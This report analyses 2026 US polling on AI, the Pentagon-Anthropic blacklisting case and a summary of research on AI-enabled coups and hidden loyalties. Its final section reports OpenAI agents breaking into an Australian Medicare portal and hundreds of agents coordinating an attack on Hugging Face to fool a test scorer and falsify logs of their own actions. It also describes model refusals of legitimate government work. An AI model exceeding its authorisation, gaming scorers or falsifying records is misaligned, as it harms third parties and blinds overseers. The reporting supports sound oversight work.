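American polls rarely mention DeepSeek, but discussions of foreign AI often cite a survey that Ipsos (2025) ran for Reuters. Of the 4,446 American adults surveyed from 13 to 18 August, 77% were concerned about "AI being used to cause political chaos by our rivals". Fewer were concerned about AI taking jobs (71%), replacing human relationships (66%) or using electricity (61%). Democrats (85%) were somewhat more concerned about political chaos than Republicans (78%).

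The question referred to "our rivals" without naming a country. Most people probably thought of China or Russia, but a Democrat under a Republican president could have thought of a domestic political rival. The Reuters article by Lange and Alper left out "by our rivals" and connected the result with realistic fake videos. Readers can therefore take the 77% as a fear of foreign states or of faked video in general, depending on which version they read.

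In the same poll, 67% agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not control. Unlike the question about rivals, this one let people answer "don't know", and 18% did, so the two results don't show that Americans fear rivals more than loss of control.

Fear of another state's AI and fear of losing control of AI lead to different policies. If the main danger is another state's AI, the obvious response is to build a better one first, and any delay helps the rival. But rushing increases the danger that nobody can control the systems. Supporters of fast development often answer this concern by saying that if America slows down, China wins.

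This holds only if China keeps going while America pauses, and America loses something by pausing that it cannot easily regain. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, and judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December. If both sides otherwise advance at the same speed, a three-month American pause would shorten a lead of six to eight months to three to five months. Chinese companies also learn from American models, so an American pause might slow them down too.

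Someone who favours speed can fairly reply that a three-month pause could easily become a two-year one, and that a few months may matter a great deal if AI begins to speed up AI research. But the case for speed assumes that whoever finishes first will control the result, and if nobody can control it, the winner's government only loses control earlier than its rival's would have.

The public doesn't seem to conclude that a race requires fewer rules. In the Ipsos poll, 70% opposed placing fewer restrictions on how AI systems are developed and used, including 67% of Republicans. Since 77% worried about rivals, at least 47% must have held both views. But nobody asked respondents to choose between restrictions and a lead over China, and some might have chosen the lead.

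### A line for incidents

The argument for speed is weaker if the United States and China both slow down, or at least warn each other of danger. Xi visited Trump in Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had already announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. The White House then said on 25 September that the countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", had agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents, and would hold their next exchange by November.

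ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government announced almost the same thing a day later but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the difference in names is probably just a matter of preference.

An incident line makes sense mainly because each side fears the other's intentions. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and could not easily tell whether anybody had ordered it. A prompt call explaining the accident could prevent retaliation, but the officials would have to believe the caller, and a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. Regular contact beforehand would help them judge whether the caller was telling the truth.

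Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about the dialogue before Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted to use it to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. Setting up the incident channel was still an aim two months after the announcement.

After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment is much broader but far vaguer, and it is known only from the US account.

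Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two countries need to define which decisions must be left to humans. Otherwise, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour takes part in every decision but may not think about any of them, and neither government could tell from outside whether the other's officers had done so.

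## The Pentagon, Anthropic and who may set an AI system's limits

The Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic, an American company, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. The Pentagon would not let a supplier decide which lawful uses were allowed, and it declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Eight months after the blacklisting, Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, a rule similar to one Anthropic had wanted in its contract.

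Both sides feared that someone else would control what Claude did. The Pentagon worried that Anthropic would make the model refuse a task during an operation, and Anthropic worried that the government would use the model to watch its own citizens. One federal court has ruled for the Pentagon and another for Anthropic.

### From two contract terms to a blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains most of the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The usage policy let Claude Gov analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not conduct mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon saw no danger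 in these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

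Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Meanwhile, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but Michael still held the conversation against Anthropic.

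At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as too dangerous to use, or to treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

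Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", in the language he had used to promote his order on neutral AI. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence.

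Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws that send challenges to different courts, so the company had to sue twice. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and a company can challenge its use in an ordinary federal court. Challenges to 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*.

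The courts ruled differently from the start. In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the breakdown in talks. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the filings and orders in that case.

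On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She read this as aimed at covert attacks, not at a company openly insisting on contract terms. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with the company.

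Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She wrote that it was free to choose its suppliers, but that the broad penalties made its conduct illegal.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reprints a Bloomberg Law passage that wrongly credits the majority opinion to Henderson.

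| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| End of the definition | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless |

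The two statutes' different wording explains much of the result. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute in her case, but he held that the statute in his case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company had "noble intentions".

It doesn't explain the disagreement about retaliation, because both courts were applying the First Amendment to the same events. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and that the company's advocacy had played no part. Lin relied on a memo that Michael wrote the day before the formal designation. He wrote that the risk had risen when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

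Each court can cite part of that memo. A company that criticised the Pentagon but signed the clause would probably have kept its contract, which supports Katsas's view. But a company that quietly refused to sign might have lost only the contract, and Hegseth's posts about "arrogance" and "betrayal" strongly suggest that the publicity affected the penalty.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit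 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has been changing suppliers without waiting for the outcome. Michael said in June that it had completed about two-thirds of its move to other companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Other parts of the government have kept working with the company, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April.

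### Can a supplier change a model after delivery?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". If this is true, it is a serious danger, because no army wants a weapon that an outsider can switch off. It would also be a clear case of redirection, since a private company would control the system and the state, as its user, would find out too late.

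Once Anthropic hands Claude to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot access, change or shut down the model, or see what anyone asks it, according to evidence that the government did not rebut. The model's weights do not change after delivery. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. Claude Gov also contains a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

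The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The law firm analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority found it enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The point about updates is rather weak, since the Pentagon decides whether to install them. The ruling therefore rests mainly on what Anthropic does before delivery.

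Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and Katsas held that this was manipulation under the statute because the company deliberately arranges how the product will function. On this reading, he wrote, the risk was a "certainty". In one of the judges' examples, a commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. According to PJ Media, Claude had also refused requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

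These examples are weaker than they sound. A model built for the public should probably be cautious with questions about dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic worked with the health agency to fix the problem. Anthropic had also built Claude Gov to handle more of the work that the ordinary model refused. Lin found that the company had received only positive feedback from its government customers, apart from the argument over usage terms.

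Still, the examples show that a trained refusal is less precise than a contract. The contract bans mass surveillance of Americans, but a model receives only a prompt and some documents, which may not show whether the people named are Americans or whether the user is checking ten people or ten million. If Anthropic trained Claude to enforce the ban, Claude would have to guess, and it would sometimes refuse a legitimate search for a foreign spy. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

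Testing reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose the Pentagon runs 3,000 prompts from ordinary missile-defence work and Claude refuses none. The Pentagon can then be about 95% confident that the model refuses fewer than one in 1,000 such prompts. But that estimate applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, and a war produces situations that nobody thought to include.

A bigger problem with the majority's definition of manipulation is that it fits every supplier. Every developer of a language model decides during training what the model will and won't do. A company that trains its model to refuse nothing has also arranged how it functions, and a model with no restraint could disrupt a military operation too. The secretary could therefore declare almost any AI company a risk, and would in practice choose the ones he disagreed with. The law firm asks whether a transport contractor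 that won't send staff into a war zone without protection is now a supply chain risk too.

Lawyers disagree about what "manipulate" means in the statute, which covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" has to mean something as hostile as the items before it. The majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to the rehearing petition as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which supports the majority's reading because Congress evidently knew how to require malice when it wanted to. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress had explained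 which threats it had in mind.

Henderson agreed with Anthropic that Congress was thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

### The case for the government

The best argument for the Pentagon is that publicly accountable officials should decide how the military uses AI, even if Anthropic is right about surveillance and weapons. Voters elect the president, who appoints a defence secretary, and the Senate confirms him. Congress can cut off his money or change the law, and courts can stop him. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him if he forbids a lawful use of a model the military depends on.

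People who like Anthropic's limits can test the argument by imagining limits they dislike. Suppose the owner of the best model thought America should stay out of European wars, and his usage policy banned using the model to help defend a NATO ally. Most of Anthropic's supporters would probably want the president to be able to overrule him, even if he had announced the ban openly and sincerely believed in it.

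The Pentagon also has a practical worry, since it buys from many suppliers. If five of them had five different policies, an officer planning an operation would have to know which model could do which part of it. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their bans, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. An officer facing incoming missiles would have no time to call, and if the model refused because of a contract term, the missiles could hit a barracks and kill soldiers.

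Katsas thought there was a real danger both that restricted models would fail in important operations and that unrestricted ones would invent targets. But in his view "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance these dangers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had filed a brief supporting the government. After Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) granted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

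This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. It's a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and no reason for Hegseth's attempt to end Anthropic's business with every defence contractor. The government argued that if the Pentagon simply decided not to buy from Anthropic, subcontractors would still be using its models. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to offer ways to deal with it.

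The phrase "all lawful uses" also offers less protection than it seems to, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and in secret programmes they may be the only ones who do. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

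### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two bans. It said Claude isn't good enough for autonomous weapons. Language models sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones. A doctor can catch an invented test result, but nobody would have time to check an invented target before an autonomous weapon fired on it. Amodei told Michael that he based his proposals on knowing how "these particular models behave", and that he was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

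This is roughly what a responsible manufacturer would say about any product. If a company built a lorry to carry up to ten tonnes, the army would not normally call the company disloyal for refusing to approve twenty. The comparison favours Anthropic less in an emergency, when the army can load the lorry with twenty tonnes and take the risk, while a model trained to refuse would still refuse.

The reliability argument would also fail if a later model identified targets better than soldiers do. Anthropic would then have to lift the ban or find another reason for it. The Pentagon tests models too, so Anthropic isn't the only one that can judge how reliable they are.

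The argument about surveillance is likely to last longer. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, for example. When people had to read through such data, the labor involved limited how many people the government could examine, so legislators had little need to set a limit in law.

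A hypothetical example shows how much that limit mattered. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to go through one person's messages, purchases and movements for a month. Watching ten million people would take 40 million hours, or 250,000 analysts working 160 hours each, which is more than almost any government could hire. If a model did the same work for a dollar a person, the cost would be $10 million a month, which is very little for the Pentagon, and this could happen without any change in the law.

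The government can answer that Congress should change the law. That is right, but Congress is slow, and it has no reason to hurry over a surveillance system that nobody outside the government knows about. Anthropic's ban would apply in the meantime, but only to Anthropic's models, which the Pentagon has replaced with products from companies that, according to Hegseth, had never raised such concerns.

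The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier may attach two conditions to a sale. Neither side asked to rule out military use. Anthropic allows Claude to help develop weapons, according to RedState, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

### The people who can say no

Some of the 250,000 analysts would have refused or talked to a newspaper, as would some doctors ordered to harm their patients. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar generalised this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought.

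A ruler who wants to seize power or hold on to it illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep the electricity running. If enough of them refuse, he fails. In August 1991 the leaders of the coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament, but the commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this restraint. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, and it would stay hidden as the model spread through the government and the army. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone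 who might resist.

The second and third of these are warnings about AI companies as much as about presidents. A company that can train a model to refuse illegal orders can also train it to obey the company. The report recommends independent checks for hidden loyalties, and rules for both developers and governments against helping with a coup. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough military AI to take over a country.

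Replacing soldiers with AI is probably far off, since Claude can't occupy a television station and armies still consist mostly of people. AI could replace analysts, censors and clerks sooner because their work is mostly reading and writing, and a government that wants to find its critics needs these workers before it needs troops.

Human refusal is also easy to overestimate. Soldiers and police have carried out many terrible orders, and few people who worked for the twentieth century's dictatorships resigned. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders might do better than they did, because it has no family to threaten and no career to advance.

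But copies of one model would all refuse an order or all obey it, whereas some people might refuse while others obeyed, and this difference matters to both sides. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing an order, about 100 will refuse. (The numbers are invented, and real soldiers influence one another.) The officer giving the order therefore knows that most of it will be carried out and that he can't keep it secret. If 1,000 copies of one model replace the soldiers, and there is a 10% chance that the model's training makes it refuse, the average number of refusals is the same. But there is a 90% chance that no copy refuses and a 10% chance that they all do.

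Davidson and his co-authors fear the 90%, since an illegal order would then meet no resistance. The Pentagon fears the 10%, because a whole defence system could stop working at once. Buying models from several suppliers would make it less likely that all the models obey an illegal order or that they all refuse a legal one. The Pentagon does buy from several suppliers, but it now requires the same clause from all of them.

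An army could also keep people in the positions where refusal matters most, as Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would have done. This protects against illegal orders only if those people have time to think and can refuse without ruining their careers.

### What the public thought

Americans seem to have sided more with Anthropic than with the government, but the extent depends on the question asked. In a Morning Consult survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, 67% said that firms have a responsibility to set limits, 47% called the penalty on Anthropic overreach and 29% called it necessary. Another survey found opinion evenly divided.

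The 67% is probably the least informative of these figures. "Responsibility" is a word people like, and few would tell a pollster that companies should behave irresponsibly. Someone could also agree that a company should set limits but think the president should be able to override those limits in a war. Their answer would count towards Anthropic's side even though they agreed with Katsas.

The question about the penalty is closer to what the courts had to decide, but it leaves out who should set the limits. A person can think both that the Pentagon should choose how it uses AI and that blacklisting the company went too far, which is roughly Lin's position. About a quarter of respondents chose neither answer, which is reasonable for a dispute over what "manipulate" means in a procurement law.

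A third wording could plausibly produce an even split. The company looks presumptuous when people are asked whether a private company or the elected government should decide how the military uses AI, but the government looks sinister when they are asked whether a company should have to help with mass surveillance of Americans. Both questions describe the same dispute, and a respondent who had not followed it would have little to go on besides the wording.

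Views on AI also depend on party. Democrats and Republicans switched places in their confidence in AI after the presidency changed parties, so some people who called the penalty overreach may have been thinking mainly of Trump. They might want a Democratic president to have the final say over a company whose owner supported Trump.

A pollster could separate these influences with a vignette experiment. Every respondent would read about a company that refuses to let the military use its model for a lawful purpose. The versions would vary in the purpose (surveillance at home or the defence of an ally), the president's party, and whether the government responds by changing supplier or by blacklisting the company. If support for the company fell sharply when the respondent's own party held the White House, that support would mostly reflect distrust of the president. If support stayed the same,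 many people would want somebody outside the government to be able to refuse.

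## AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026, and what the polls recorded

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who may tell a model what to do. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. In June, an agent that was looking up health statistics got into an Australian government website. In July, hundreds of agents attacked an American technology company during a test of their hacking skills. The polls can't show whether these incidents changed what the public fears, though they may have, since most people had previously seen machines exceed their orders only in films.

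### An agent in the Medicare portal

According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, OpenAI had asked the agent a harmless question about how much public money was spent on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

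The portal holds no records of individual patients. The agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the Australians it had found no evidence that the agent accessed any credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo reports that the agent looked at credentials.

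By 12 August, almost eight weeks after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of old agent runs. The company first told someone in Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, about three months after the breach happened.

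Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the incident public in late September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long". He was right, since OpenAI was responsible for 83 days of the delay, but his own government was responsible for the last nine. The tabled messages show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, in The Straits Times, reports that he began with an apology and that Sam Altman, the head of the company, had declined to come. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which may explain why they wrote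 to a security inbox but not why they waited 29 days.

More importantly, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia therefore learned of it only because the company searched its own records and chose to report what it found. The government is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a duty would have shortened the 29 days, but not the eight weeks in which OpenAI didn't know about the breach.

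Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen and that an alarm goes off if a model misuses the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much better than 83 days, though the monitoring evidently didn't prevent the hack.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, wants tests to examine how an agent carries out a task, not just whether it succeeds. She made the point in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The Medicare agent might have passed a test that checked only the figure for skin medicines.

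### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

Hugging Face runs a site where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

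Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for another way to pass, and within hours they could produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they assumed that the automated scorer would also read the record of how they got their answers, and many then tried to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack's main purpose seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

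The assumption was wrong. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had.

Their conduct was still alarming. Agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which companies rely on to find out what their agents did. The investigators found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

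The evidence about motive is the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. This reasoning is good evidence of what an action was for, but it doesn't show that an agent wanted anything the way a person does.

The investigators' independence also had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, partly because they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit considering that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by what they wrote. Their conclusion about motive is still the best available, because they read the agents'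 unedited reasoning in over a thousand transcripts.

The Planned Obsolescence blog post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one, though this is only its author's personal view.

### "Rogue", "escaped" and "infiltrated"

Journalists mostly described these agents in the language of spy stories and science fiction. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) referred to a "rogue AI agent". iTnews' headline *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* made the agent sound like a spy. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that companies could no longer guarantee that agents wouldn't "swarm and escape" their test environments.

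"Swarm and escape" fairly describes what happened in July. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together and got out of the environment that should have confined them. "Escape" doesn't fit the Medicare agent well, because its job was to look for information online, so it didn't have to break out of anything before it broke into a website. The word also suggests a program that has left its owner's computers and now runs somewhere else on its own. The July agents reached outside systems during an OpenAI test, and their activity fell off after many of their runs had ended.

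The agents were "rogue" in the sense that nobody had ordered either break-in. But the word usually also implies abandoning an assigned job to serve oneself, and these agents were still pursuing the goals OpenAI had set, a spending figure in one case and a passing score in the other. They are more like the humanoids of "With Folded Hands", which follow their directive much too far, than like Skynet.

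By October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from several major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Such behaviour can happen often across a company and still be very unlikely in any one run. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs. If there were two billion and 800 went badly wrong (both figures are guesses), the rate was one in 2.5 million. The 800 includes the 700 or so runs that attacked Hugging Face and one for each of 100 other organisations. At that rate, a random check of a few thousand runs would almost certainly miss them all, just as tests can miss a rare backdoor.

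The word "infiltrated" correctly conveys that the agent entered without permission and went unnoticed, but it also implies that somebody sent it to spy. "Medicare hack" is misleading too, since readers will probably think of patients' records. KBC's report used "rogue" and "infiltrated" but also called the data "non-sensitive", which gives readers a better idea of the damage.

OpenAI's own wording understates what happened. Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super-sophisticated", and the company said its models "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI did not intend the breach, but its agent ran commands on a government server without permission, and the Australian government is examining whether that broke the law. Both "rogue" and "accidental" also draw attention away from the company's decision to run an agent without the usual safeguards or close monitoring.

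The agents clearly did more than anyone had authorised, but it is harder to judge whether OpenAI had lost control of them. The company could presumably have ended the Medicare run at any moment. But stopping a system in time requires knowing that it has gone wrong, and OpenAI found out almost eight weeks later. A hospital that let an agent work on its records would have the same problem, even if every doctor could turn the agent off.

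Kwon also told the committee that other people might deliberately do what OpenAI's agents had done by accident. The skills that got an agent into the Medicare portal would be just as useful to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. The incidents therefore give people grounds to worry both that AI will do harm on its own and that people will use it to do harm, and pollsters have been asking about both worries.

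### Polls before and after

Most of the year's polls came too early to measure a reaction to these incidents. Anthropic surveyed Americans in November and December 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers one wave of interviews in February and March and another that ended on 19 July, within a week of the attack on Hugging Face. Pew Research Center found 52% more concerned than excited about AI in late June, a few days after the Medicare breach, which nobody knew about yet.

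CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) draws on interviews from 16 to 18 September, after the reports on Hugging Face but before Albanese's announcement. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC appeared in October, when both incidents were public (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the latest of its annual surveys with Bentley University, came out in September, but people may have answered the survey well before then.

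To measure a change in opinion, pollsters must ask the same question in the same way at least twice, to similar people or preferably the same people. A single poll, even one taken close to an event, can't show a change. Pew Research Center, Gallup and Annenberg have repeated questions this way.

| Question | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
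| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will reduce jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
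| Opposed to new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

The share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose eight points in the past year, to 39%, while Pew Research Center's measure of negative views rose two points. Gallup's figure was 40% in 2023, so its recent rise mostly reversed an earlier improvement. Pew's has also barely changed since 2023, so Americans as a whole are about as negative about AI as they were three years ago.

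In both series, adults under 30 became more negative within a year, by eight points at Pew Research Center and eleven at Gallup. Pew's figure is from June, so the incidents can't have caused the eight-point rise.

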